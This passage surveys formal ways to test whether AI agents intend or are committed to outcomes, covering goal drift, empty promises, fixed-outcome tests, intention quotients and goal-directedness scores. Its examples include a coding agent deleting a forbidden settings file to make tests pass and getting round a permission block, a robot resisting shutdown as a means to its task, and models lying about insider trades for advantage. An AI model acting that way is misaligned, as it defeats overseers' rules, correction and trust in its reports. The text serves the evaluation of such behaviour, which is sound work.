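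The delivery drone that flies diagonally over the no-fly zone shows how this would work. It expects to have 1.4 units left to fly after its first move, to the centre. If wind pushes it onto a neighbouring edge square instead, it has 2.4 left, which is worse. But if a freak tailwind carried it to a square one unit short of its destination, it would be better off than expected, even though it had missed the centre. So by this test, the drone seems to have been aiming to finish the trip, with the centre only a way of getting there.

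This makes a fair case that model-free agents act *for* outcomes. They don't meet Bratman's criteria, though:

- **Settling.** The drone doesn't decide anything in advance. It looks up each move when it arrives at a square.
- **Resisting reconsideration.** It has no earlier decision to reopen. If the wind moves it, it just looks up the new square.
- **Searching for means.** Training did the searching, and none of it happens during the flight.
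- **Ruling out conflicting options.** The drone never considers options, so it has none to exclude. Ashton and Franklin describe a "shield", a separate component that blocks actions which would break a rule, and this does resemble Bratman's filter. But the developer usually adds it from outside.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a model-free agent may count as intentional only when considered together with the environment it trained in. Such an agent can therefore have direct intent without committed intent. Stopping it halfway through a flight doesn't interrupt a plan, so a safety evaluator can just check what the policy does from each square.

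A language-model agent is an intermediate case. Its weights are fixed during a run, like the drone's table, but a plan it wrote earlier in the run can serve as a prior intention if the model keeps to it.

### Whether language-model agents stick to a goal

**Goal drift** is an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal. In a 2025 technical report, Arike and colleagues gave language-model agents a goal in their standing instructions, then put them in situations that pushed them towards competing objectives. The best agent, a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some degree. Drift was associated with a growing tendency to copy patterns from earlier in the run as the text got longer.

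This last finding is a problem for treating steady behaviour as commitment. An agent that has done the same thing forty times may do it again because the pattern is in the text, and from outside this looks just like sticking to a plan. The models are also old by now, so the 100,000-token figure is weak evidence of how long current agents can hold a goal.

Boddy and Joseph also criticize benchmarks of long-running agents in general for failing to distinguish persistence from ability. An agent that loses track of its goal may not have been committed to it, or it may just be bad at long tasks.

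An agent's promises are a separate matter from what it persists in. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, study a chatbot that says "I will remind you tomorrow" when it will not run again until the user writes. They call such a promise an empty commitment because nothing in the system's tools or setup could carry it out. They collected 293 requests that invite these promises, such as requests to set a reminder or remember an allergy for next time, and then tested four small open-weight models (8 to 14 billion parameters) in five setups. One setup had no tools, one had basic tools such as a clock, and the other three added a scheduler, a memory and a way to pass the request to a human team, respectively.

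With no tools and no information about their situation, the models failed in 45.9% of responses. In 37.2% they made an empty promise, and in 8.7% they claimed to have done something they had not. Tang and colleagues used a language model as the judge, which flagged too many responses compared with human labels. Their most conservative correction puts the failure rate at 31.5% or more. About half the requests came from templates the researchers wrote, and these produced more failures than requests from real sources.

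When the researchers told the models that they could not act between messages, the failure rate fell from 45.9% to 25.0%. This suggests that many of the empty promises came from a false belief about the setup, and by Bratman's criteria a speaker with a false belief can still intend to keep a promise. The remaining failures are harder to read as intentions, because a model that promises to act after the conversation when it has just read that it can't is either not using the information or producing a polite phrase.

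The other result is that when the small models had a scheduler, they failed to call it for 7.6% of the promises that needed it. This excludes replies that mainly asked the user for a detail such as the time, which is a reasonable way to fill in a partial plan. On Bratman's account, a plan with no means is incoherent, and someone who intends to send a reminder and has a scheduler should use it. Telling the models the facts about their setup didn't help. Having them rewrite bad replies made the replies more honest but didn't get any more reminders scheduled.

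OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did much better. It failed in only 4.4% of responses when it had no tools, and when it had a scheduler, it failed to call it for 1.2% of its promises. However, it also graded its own replies. If the figures are roughly right, empty promises are mostly a problem with small models.

Tang and colleagues tested single replies to harmless requests, and an agent that fails to set a reminder might still be very persistent about something else. But their results show that an agent can state an intention without acting on it. The halted coding agent's announcement that it will delete the file is therefore weak evidence of commitment by itself. The evidence would be stronger if the agent had already copied the file elsewhere or drafted a command.

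### A test for committed intent

Bratman's criteria and the conditions for dropping a persistent goal suggest three things to try on an agent that can't be read like a belief-desire-intention program. The evaluator can interrupt it with unrelated work, block the means it has chosen, and bring about its supposed goal in some other way. For the settings file, different explanations predict different results:

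| If the agent ... | after unrelated work, it ... | when the deletion command fails, it ... | when the tests already pass, it ... |
|---|---|---|---|
| is settled on passing the tests | goes back to the tests | looks for another way to pass them, which may not involve the file | leaves the file alone |
| is settled on removing the file | goes back to the file | tries another way to remove it | removes it anyway |
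| deletes such files out of habit | deletes it only if the situation still looks familiar | repeats the command or moves on | may delete it anyway |

No single column is enough. An agent that deletes the file although the tests already pass might want the file gone or might be acting out of habit, and blocking the command helps distinguish the two. An agent that returns to the tests after an interruption may do so only because the user's instructions are still in view. This hardly matters for safety if the instructions will also stay in view in deployment. If they won't, the evaluator should repeat the test with the instructions further back in the record or removed.

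The blocking test is the most informative for prohibited conduct, but it is easy to get wrong. An agent may fail to find another route because it isn't clever enough, so the evaluator should check whether it gets round similar obstacles when the goal is harmless. The agent may also take a message like "Permission denied" as a sign that it shouldn't be doing this. If it then stops and reports the problem, it may have been committed to the plan until then and reconsidered for a good reason. Giving up therefore doesn't show that the agent wasn't committed, though finding a way round the block is strong evidence that it was.

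The stopping test depends on what the agent believes. If the tests pass but the agent never sees the result, it has no reason to stop, so the evaluator has to make sure the agent has read the result before concluding anything if it carries on. The stopping test is simple and related to the fixed-outcome tests that researchers use to work out which outcomes an agent acts to bring about.

All three tests can miss an agent that is committed to the act only under some condition, such as when nobody is watching. Their results can also vary between runs, so the verdict should be a proportion, such as "it found another way to delete the file in 34 of 50 blocked runs", rather than "it was committed".

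How far the halted agent had got matters too, but early steps don't prove much. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on intention contrasts buying flour and eggs in order to bake with turning on the oven a week later. An agent that has only listed the folder's contents is like the person who has only bought the ingredients. The evaluator can let many copies continue in a sandbox from the point where the run stopped, and count how many delete the file. If nearly all of them do, it is fair to say that the stopped agent was settled on deleting it. If a third of them do, the run could have ended with or without the deletion.

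## Testing which outcomes an agent acts for

A gardener who waters her plants to make them grow would have no reason to water them if they were going to grow anyway. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) base their definition of intention on this observation in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would become just as good for the agent if it also caused that outcome. The stopping test for coding agents uses the same idea.

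The definition separates purposes from side effects. Suppose Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would still want the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, but not if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intends to get the payment but not to destroy the car. The definition therefore covers what lawyers call direct intent but not oblique intent. Under it, a coding agent that empties a folder knowing that a protected file is inside doesn't intend to delete that file.

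An agent's intent also depends on its beliefs. In an old philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he gets nervous, loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wants his uncle dead, but he doesn't know who the pedestrian is, so he doesn't intend to kill his uncle by running him over.

### The choice as a causal model

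Ward and colleagues make this precise with a structural causal influence model, which consists of a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects and a rule for how each variable depends on its direct causes. The agent sets the decision variable, the world sets the chance variables, and the utility variables are numbers the agent tries to maximize. Random factors from outside the diagram also affect the variables, and a setting assigns a value to each factor. A setting and a policy determine the value of every variable in the diagram.

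The main example is a system that recommends videos. Each user is equally likely to prefer comedy or drama, and the system knows which. It can show comedy, drama or addictive content. Users watch if the content matches their preference or is addictive, and the system earns 1 if they watch and 0 if they don't. Always showing addictive content therefore earns 1, as does a "helpful" policy of showing users what they like. Always showing comedy earns 0.5 on average, because the drama lovers don't watch.

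The full definition compares the policy the agent follows, π, with a reference policy, π̂, which is one it could have followed instead. The agent intentionally causes an outcome O in a setting *e* if it meets three conditions:

- O belongs to some set of outcomes Y, and *e* belongs to a set of settings W in which the evaluator holds those outcomes fixed. (Strictly, each outcome in Y has its own W.)
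- For some reference policy π̂, E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y fixed in W].
- No smaller Y and no smaller W would satisfy that inequality.

E[U] is expected utility. "Fixed" means that the outcomes in Y take the values they would have had under π, even though the agent follows π̂. The inequality therefore holds when the alternative policy π̂ is at least as good as the actual policy π once Y is fixed.

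Suppose the system always shows addictive content, and the reference policy is to always show comedy. The left side is 1 and the right side, with nothing fixed, is 0.5. If we fix the drama lovers' behaviour to watching, as it would be under the addictive policy, always showing comedy also earns 1, because the comedy lovers watch by choice and the drama lovers' watching is fixed. The inequality then holds, so the system intends the drama lovers to watch. It doesn't intend this for the comedy lovers, who would watch under either policy. Fixing their behaviour doesn't raise the right side, so the third condition excludes them.

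The test uses a set Y because agents can act for several reasons at once. In an example from an earlier paper, Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus and Rufus's lunch companion, Sibella. Each death is worth 50 units to him. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa, so testing the deaths one at a time would suggest that he intends neither. If both were going to die anyway, he would have no reason to plant the bomb, so he intends both. Y must also be as small as possible, which excludes side effects, such as the newsletter that a charity sends to a donor who gave for other reasons.

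The settings account for cases where an outcome the agent wants happens by luck. For example, a spy might send false signals to lead enemy submarines into a minefield. If a signal never arrives and a submarine enters the minefield by chance, the spy didn't intentionally cause that, even though the spy wanted it to happen.

### Reference policies

The result for the video system changes if the only alternative is the helpful policy. That policy already earns 1 with nothing fixed, so the smallest Y that satisfies the inequality is the empty set, and the system intends nothing. This can be true even though the software exists to make people watch, because the comparison covers only why the system shows addictive content rather than what people like. The system's utility gives it no reason to prefer one to the other.

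If the reference set contains both alternatives, the result depends on how one reads the third condition. The system still counts as intending people to watch when compared with always showing comedy. But if an evaluator compares it only with the best alternative in the set, which is the helpful policy, the system again doesn't count as having that intention.

The idea of a chosen reference set comes from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They compare an action with the best alternative in the set, and use an example to show how the earlier method of comparing it with every other action can go wrong. Daniel, a philanthropist, values each school and each clinic he supports at 1. One programme supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, another supports 2 schools and 5 clinics, and either has an overhead of 1. He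 picks the first, which is worth 8, over the second, which is worth 6. Intuitively, he intends to support both schools and clinics. But if he were going to get the 5 schools anyway, the second programme would be worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, so he would switch, and schools alone seem to explain his choice. Suppose instead that the only reference action is doing nothing, which is worth 0. If he were going to get only the schools or only the clinics anyway, doing nothing would be worth 5 or 4, and he would still pick the first programme. He would do nothing only if he were going to get both anyway, so he intends both.

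Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the set of actions should often include a default, such as doing nothing, and sometimes the choice society regards as right. They accept that people may disagree about which actions belong in it.

The same disagreement could determine whether a coding agent counts as having intended a forbidden deletion. Suppose passing the tests is worth 1 to the agent, it loses nothing by deleting the settings file, and the effort of a proper repair subtracts 0.2. Deleting the file is then worth 1, so an alternative explains the deletion if holding some outcome fixed raises the alternative's value to 1.

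| Alternative to deleting the file | Its value | If the tests pass anyway | If the file is gone anyway | What the agent intends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and report the failure | 0 | 1 | 1 | to remove the file and pass the tests |
| Repair the code properly | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | to save effort |

Both rows are right. The agent deleted the file instead of stopping because it wanted the tests to pass, and instead of repairing the code because deletion was less work. But an evaluator who considers only the proper repair will conclude that the agent did not intend the deletion. It is better to include both alternatives and to state in the verdict which one the deletion was compared with. In general, the set of alternatives should contain at least one policy that obeys the rules and does worse by the agent's own standards, since only such a policy can show what the agent gained by breaking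 the rules.

### Repairs to the earlier definition

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner first work out which variables an agent intends to affect, then say that the agent intends to bring about the best value of those variables that it considers possible. For example, a surgeon who operates on a patient with lung cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives. The surgeon intends the patient to live, so if the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend the death.

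Ward and colleagues argue that this second step can pick the wrong outcome. Suppose some users fall asleep with the app running, which earns the video system more than anything else could. The system can't make anyone fall asleep. Sleeping users are still the best possible outcome, so the earlier definition implies that the system intends them and doesn't intend ordinary watching, even though it chose its policy to get ordinary watching. Ward and colleagues avoid both errors by asking which outcomes, in which settings, give the agent its reason to act. They keep the first step and prove that if an agent intends to affect a variable under the earlier definition, it also intentionally causes at least one of that variable's outcomes under theirs.

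They also let unlikely outcomes count as intended, which is one of Ashton's requirements for a definition of algorithmic intent. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner are less comfortable with this and would rather say that someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win than that he intends to.

Both definitions depend on how the evaluator divides the world into variables. In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and pulling a lever diverts it onto a loop where it will hit one man, whose body will stop it. Whoever pulls the lever intends the man's death if the model has a single variable for the hit and the death, but intends only the hit if the model has a separate variable for each. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think a single variable is appropriate if the agent can't imagine hitting the man without killing him.

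The settings file raises the same problem. "The file is no longer in the folder" and "the contents of the file are lost" could be treated as one variable or two. An agent that needs the file out of the way intends the loss only if they are one variable. An evaluator can test whether the agent is after the loss itself by making the file as easy to move as to delete. If the agent still deletes it, it may be after more than getting the file out of the way.

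A related problem arises when one outcome leads to another. Suppose good grades will get a student a job. She values the grades at 10, the job at 10 and the effort of studying at −1, so studying is worth 19 to her. If she were going to get good grades anyway, she would also get the job and would be better off not studying, so the grades alone satisfy the inequality. The job alone doesn't, because it is worth only 10 without the grades. The smallest set is therefore just the grades, so she seems not to intend to get the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her. The same arithmetic applies to Ward and colleagues' definition, so an evaluator who fixes only the final outcome can miss an intention to achieve it.

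### Causes, paths and instrumental goals

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. An actual cause is usually something without which the outcome would not have happened, but the term also covers cases where a backup would have produced the same outcome. For example, if Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock, her throw is an actual cause even if Billy would have broken the bottle had she not thrown.

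An agent therefore can't intentionally cause an outcome that it believes it cannot affect. By this test, the coding agent that followed Windows junctions into its user's live files did not intentionally affect those files, provided that its model did not connect the old environment to the originals.

An agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a chain of arrows in the diagram leads from its decision to the outcome and on to its utility, so the diagram alone can rule out an intention. If such a chain exists, some choice of rules and probabilities makes the agent intend the outcome, but we need the actual rules and probabilities to tell whether it does.

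An agent can also intend instrumental goals, which are outcomes it pursues as a means to something else. A robot that fetches coffee has to get the beans, work the espresso machine, and stop anyone from switching it off before it finishes. The robot intends all of these steps, including resisting shutdown, because they are means to getting the coffee. If someone guaranteed that nobody would switch it off, it could skip the resistance.

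An *instrumental control incentive*, an earlier concept from AI safety research, requires the same path. An agent has such an incentive if being able to control an outcome separately from its other effects would change how well it does. The incentive shows what an optimal agent would have reason to control, whereas an intention explains why this particular agent chose its policy. If the diagram is right, an evaluator can therefore use it to list the outcomes an agent might intend before running any tests. For an agent built on a language model, however, the arrows that lead to its utility are mostly guesswork.

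*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores a policy by how well the hypothesis that it is pursuing a goal predicts its behaviour. The paper proves that if a decision affects a final outcome only through certain intermediate steps, the policy is at least as goal-directed towards those steps as towards the final outcome. An evaluator may therefore find evidence of a goal in an agent's near-term behaviour without knowing its long-term goal.

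### Inferring intention from behaviour

The definition so far requires the agent's utility and beliefs, which nobody can observe directly in a language model. Ward and colleagues therefore add a version that relies on behaviour alone. It builds on a criterion from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), under which an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent by this criterion, because it would not adjust if the pipe were wider.

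Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse on ice. The mouse can go left or right, slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and finds the cheese on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If the mouse learns before choosing that the cheese is now usually on the left, it should go left if it is acting to get the cheese. If it learns this only afterwards, its choice is not evidence about its goal.

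On this criterion, most policies trained by reinforcement learning are not agents. Their weights are frozen after training, so they can't adapt when their actions start to have different effects. The training process does adapt, since it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. Kenton and colleagues count the policy and its training together as the agent, and they treat a thermostat and its designers the same way. The drone that looks up each move in a table therefore gets its aims from the process that filled in the table.

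Ward and colleagues represent an adaptive agent as a *policy oracle*, a function that takes a change to the world and returns the policy the agent would then follow. The agent behaviourally intends an outcome if that outcome belongs to the smallest set of outcomes and settings that, when fixed, changes the policy. An evaluator can apply this test without knowing what the agent values.

This version provably agrees with the original under two assumptions. The agent must be *robustly optimal*, meaning it maximises its expected utility under every change to the world. It must also prefer its actual policy to the reference policy only when the actual policy is strictly better.

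Much of the proof is a short argument by contradiction. Suppose an agent switches from π to π̂ when an outcome is fixed, but didn't intend the outcome in the original sense. Fixing the outcome at the value it has under π doesn't change how well π does. Since the agent didn't intend the outcome in that sense, π must still be strictly better than π̂ with the outcome fixed. So the agent switched to a worse policy, which an optimal agent would not do.

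The assumption about ties rules out the awkward comparison between addictive and helpful content, because an agent that satisfies it would never choose addictive content over an equally good alternative. Real systems can violate either assumption. An agent that keeps working out of habit after the tests pass will seem not to have intended them to pass. If an agent instead changes course because the new situation confuses it, it will seem to have intended whatever outcome the evaluator held fixed.

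Ward and colleagues also rely on a result from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). If an agent adapts well to many changes, an observer can reconstruct its causal model from its decisions alone. In simulations of simple choices between two options, the observer recovered the causal structure with high accuracy even when the agents made fairly large mistakes. But the observer could intervene on the hidden variables behind each decision, which is much easier in a simulation than with recorded data.

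### Tests on CoinRun and GPT-4

CoinRun is a video game in which the player collects a coin at the right-hand end of each level. In 2022, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always there, and then moved the coin. The agent ignored it and ran to the end. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it kept running. Being given the coin did not change its policy, so by the behavioural definition it had not been acting to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in varied places did change its route.

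Ward and colleagues point out that this test checks only one outcome. Strictly, an evaluator should try every combination of outcomes that includes the coin, which isn't feasible. The test shows that getting the coin was not by itself a sufficient reason for the first agent to run to the end.

Ward and colleagues then tried the definition on GPT-4, a 2023 model that is now several generations old. When a user who may be having a heart attack asks whether to chew an aspirin, GPT-4 advises calling the emergency services and not self-treating. If the user adds that an ambulance is already on the way, GPT-4 recommends the aspirin. They take this change as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to get medical help.

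In another test, GPT-4 had instructions to make the user say "banana". It dropped hints about a long yellow fruit and stopped when the user mentioned a banana. When the user mentioned an apple, it kept hinting. When the instructions added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 first steered the conversation towards monkeys, then moved on to bananas once the user had said "monkey", as expected of an agent with an instrumental goal.

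The last test gave a wrong result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text to teach the user to make explosives, since it refused once the user claimed to know how already.

Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the user mentioned C-4, in which case it was like Louis, who didn't know who the pedestrian was. Or it may have already understood the text, and the mention of C-4 led it to give avoiding harm more weight against being helpful. In that case, they say, the instruction may have been intentional. But an agent can knowingly cause an outcome while acting for another reason, and the user's learning to make C-4 looks more like a side effect of a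 helpful translation.

The problem is that the added sentence both guaranteed the outcome and told GPT-4 that the text was about explosives. A control would separate these effects by adding only "This is about C-4", which names the topic without guaranteeing the outcome. If GPT-4 refused that too, its original refusal would be no evidence of what it had been aiming at. The aspirin test needs a similar control, since news of an ambulance might also convince the model that the emergency is real.

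These were demonstrations, with one printed exchange for each condition and no rates. Ward and colleagues counted a response as a change of policy if its meaning differed, which they acknowledge can be hard to judge. Under their definition, any change in policy counts, however small. If a coding agent deletes a file in 40 of 50 runs, and in 36 of 50 when the outcome is fixed, an evaluator has to decide whether its policy has changed.

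Coding agents are easier to test than chatbots in one respect, because an evaluator can make the tests pass and let the agent run them. An evaluator can only tell a chatbot that an ambulance is coming, and the chatbot may not believe it. In 2026, investigators went further with coding agents by replaying recorded runs with one detail edited.

### Later extensions and criticisms

Ward and colleagues say it is unclear how far language models use a causal model in a robustly optimal way. Their method also requires the evaluator and the agent to share the same causal model, a condition that failed in the C-4 case. For the reasons given in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, an evaluator who edits a prompt can't easily tell whether the edit changed the model's motive, or only its beliefs or the role it is playing.

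MacDermott and colleagues score how goal-directed a policy is instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, one that always does so scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. The score depends heavily on which variables are chosen, and two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference leads them into different situations. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that testing behaviour under interventions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might distinguish real goals from ones that only happen to fit the data.

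Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, adopt Ward and colleagues' definition but apply it to how an algorithm is designed. This is simpler when someone has written down the algorithm's purpose, but it would miss cases they describe in which language models misled people although nobody had made deception an objective.

No definition of intent is generally accepted. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that lists Ward and colleagues' work among recent accounts, calls consensus on a formal definition an open problem. It notes that a standard textbook on multi-agent systems called the attempt "the road to hell".

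The most useful refinement for safety may be to compare errors that benefit the agent with errors that don't. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, starts with a program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and conceals the trade, which looks like deceit, but whether it conceals the trade doesn't depend on what concealment would achieve.

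Shkolnikov tests whether a model lies for advantage by comparing two false reports: denying a trade it made, which lets it keep its gains, and confessing to a trade it never made, which gains it nothing. A merely unreliable model should make both mistakes, while one that lies for advantage should mostly make the first. He also looks at the scores the model gives to possible answers before it picks one at random, since a model that strongly favours the truth will still produce a falsehood occasionally.

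In experiments on two families of open-weight models, Shkolnikov found that some behaviour that looked deceptive lacked the corresponding mechanism. In other cases, changing what the recipient knew changed how much the model favoured a false report, which is the kind of dependence the fixed-outcome test is meant to detect. He cautions that even this doesn't show that the aim originated in the model, because a prompt or training data may have supplied it. The origin matters less to an evaluator deciding whether to deploy the policy, because if a common kind of prompt supplies the aim, the model will lie for advantage whenever it receives such a prompt.

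## Measuring how closely a policy steers towards an event

Suppose a self-driving car hits a pedestrian on a crosswalk. To judge whether its software was steering towards the collision, an investigator can compare how likely the collision was under the software's policy with how likely it would have been under other policies. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) turns this comparison into two numbers. The method requires the agent's whole policy and a model of the world it acts in, but no guess about what the agent values.

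### Scope of agency and the intention quotient

The model is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. Each state fully describes the situation at one moment. The event under investigation is a set of states, such as all those in which the car and the pedestrian collide.

From any state *s*, a program called a probabilistic model checker can calculate the chance that the agent will eventually reach the event. P_π(*s*) is this chance under the agent's actual policy π. P_max(*s*) and P_min(*s*) are the highest and lowest chances that any policy in a chosen reference set would give. The method combines them in two formulas:

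- **Scope of agency:** σ(*s*) = P_max(*s*) − P_min(*s*)
- **Intention quotient:** ρ_π(*s*) = (P_π(*s*) − P_min(*s*)) / (P_max(*s*) − P_min(*s*))

The scope of agency measures how much the agent's choices can change the probability of the event. The quotient is 0 if no reference policy would make the event less likely, and 1 if none would make it more likely.

Suppose the most careful driver would hit the pedestrian with probability 0.1, the most murderous with probability 0.9, and the software with probability 0.8. The scope of agency is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the quotient is (0.8 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.875, which is fairly strong evidence that the software was steering towards the collision. Now suppose the car is skidding on ice and will hit the pedestrian with probability between 0.10 and 0.12, whatever the driver does. If the software's probability is 0.12, its quotient is 0.02 / 0.02 = 1, the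 highest possible. But this is almost no evidence of intent, because the software had almost no influence on the outcome.

For a whole run, the scope of agency is the unweighted average over its states. The quotient is an average weighted by scope of agency, which simplifies to the sum of P_π − P_min divided by the sum of P_max − P_min. A run of the two states above has a scope of agency of 0.41 and a quotient of 0.72 / 0.82, or about 0.88.

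The investigator also sets thresholds. Cano Córdoba and colleagues count a run with a scope of agency of at least 0.5 as evidence of intent if its quotient is at least 0.75, and as evidence against intent if its quotient is at most 0.25. They leave all other runs undecided, including the two-state run. In *Towards Responsible AI*, the thesis that extends the method, Cano Córdoba calls these values "reasonable arbitrary choices" and suggests adapting them to the standard of proof, which is higher in a criminal trial than in a civil one. A quotient of 0.75 means that the policy is three quarters of the way from the least to the most dangerous one, not that the probability of guilt is 75%.

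Averaging the scope of agency over a run can hide a step where the agent's choice was decisive. If a car accelerates towards a pedestrian when its choice determines whether it hits them (a gap of 1), then skids out of control for nine steps (a gap of 0), the average is only 0.1. This leaves the run undecided, even though the first step may be strong evidence of intent.

The reference set matters here, as in the fixed-outcome test. Cano Córdoba and colleagues exclude policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, because comparison with a car that never moves would make every other driver look reckless. For a coding agent, the equivalent question is whether the set includes refusing the task. If it includes only policies that finish the task, and finishing requires deleting the settings file, then P_min and P_max are both 1. The scope of agency is then zero and the quotient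 is 0 / 0, so the method can't be used to identify intent.

### Adding scenarios when the evidence is thin

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tried the method on a simulated road 60 metres long, with a slippery stretch and a parked truck that hid a pedestrian from the car. At each step the car could brake, accelerate or coast. The model had about 120,000 states. They wrote the car's policy by hand so that it would drive to the end of the road and hit the pedestrian if it could, and they constructed a run that ended in a collision. This run had a quotient of 0.73 but a scope of agency of only 0.18, so whether the car intended the collision remained undecided.

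In such cases the method adds counterfactual scenarios, which are variations on the original run. An expert can propose them, for example by asking what would have happened without the truck, or a computer can generate them. In the experiment, the car and the pedestrian went through the same positions and speeds as in the original run, while the computer varied the slippery stretch, the pedestrian's caution and the presence of the truck. Each new run still had to end in a collision, and some action had to be able to lead from each state to the next, even if the car's policy would not have chosen it. The scores therefore cover some situations that the car might never have got into by following its policy.

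The computer added scenarios in batches of five. After one batch the quotient was 0.78 and the scope of agency 0.33. After four batches they were 0.84 and 0.50, enough for a verdict of intent. Cano Córdoba and colleagues then compared this driver with a reckless one, which ignored the pedestrian, and a cautious one:

| Driver | Runs scored | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
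| Hits the pedestrian if it can | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Intent |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 (the limit) | 0.53 | 0.64 | Undecided |
| Cautious | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | No intent |

The original run alone could not separate these drivers with any confidence. The final verdicts match how the drivers were designed, but they come from one road and three handwritten policies. Cano Córdoba calls the experiment a toy example and says that a proper validation would compare the scores with people's judgments of intent. The printed definition of a collision also seems to contain an error. It covers any state where the car and pedestrian are within 5 metres of each other along the road *or* across it, and the "or" should presumably be "and".

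The thesis also uses these quantities to define commitment. Cohen and Levesque's agents drop a persistent goal only when they believe it is achieved or impossible, and Cano Córdoba replaces those beliefs with probabilities. An agent is committed to an event if, from some step of the run onwards, its quotient stays high whenever the event is neither almost impossible nor almost certain.

This definition is too easy to satisfy. In any run that ends in the event, the event is certain in the last state, so the condition holds there and the agent counts as committed. An evaluator would have to specify how early the steady stretch must begin.

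### How well a goal predicts behaviour

Other researchers measure goal-directedness, which is how strongly a system pursues a goal. MacDermott and colleagues give a score of 0.19 to the mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. For each level of success the mouse could have, they take the most random policy that achieves it, and then they pick the policy that best predicts the mouse's moves. Here that policy also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19.

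A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always gets it, because its behaviour is just as predictable. MacDermott and colleagues say that a minus sign could mark such cases. The maximum score also grows with the number of decisions, reaching 6.9 for ten left-or-right choices, so an evaluator can't directly compare scores from tasks of different lengths.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a small grid where an agent walks to a goal beside a cliff and wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. The best policy scored 37.8 when the goal was one square and 16.8 when it was three squares. A larger goal is easier to reach, so more policies succeed and success is weaker evidence of trying. However, the score rose slightly, to 18.9, for a four-square goal, which doesn't fit this explanation. When the researchers searched for the goal that best predicted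 the agent's behaviour, the scores stayed between 32.1 and 35.4, because the policies always headed for the nearest goal squares. The goal that best explains an agent's behaviour can therefore be narrower than the one its designer set.

Some philosophers doubt that such scores measure anything objective. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that the scores measure only how well a formal model fits a system. One of their examples is a mouse in a maze with no cheese, where wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other. Another is a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. The scope of agency is zero in both cases, because every policy gives the event the same probability.

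Their point about granularity is harder to answer. They ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Similarly, an agent that always empties a folder has a quotient of 1 for emptying the folder, for deleting the settings file, and for deleting every other file in it. An evaluator can't tell from the score which of these events the agent was aiming for.

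### Agents that try and fail

Both kinds of score can also miss an agent that pursues a goal badly. In MacDermott and colleagues' grid, a policy that took a random action just 10% of the time scored only 2.4 for the set goal. Similarly, suppose an agent tries as hard as it can to get round a permission block and succeeds 20% of the time, while an expert would succeed 90% of the time and a well-behaved agent never would. Its intention quotient is 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22, with a scope of agency of 0.9. Under the thresholds above, this even counts as evidence that the agent *didn't* intend to get round the block.

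One way to fix this is to compare the agent with the best it could do itself. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as

GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_random]) / (E[R_best] − E[R_random])

where E[R] is the expected reward and "best" means the best policy available to an agent with the same capabilities. An agent that acts at random scores 0, and one that makes full use of its capabilities scores 1 even if it often fails. If random behaviour never gets round the permission block, the clumsy agent scores 0.2 / 0.2 = 1.

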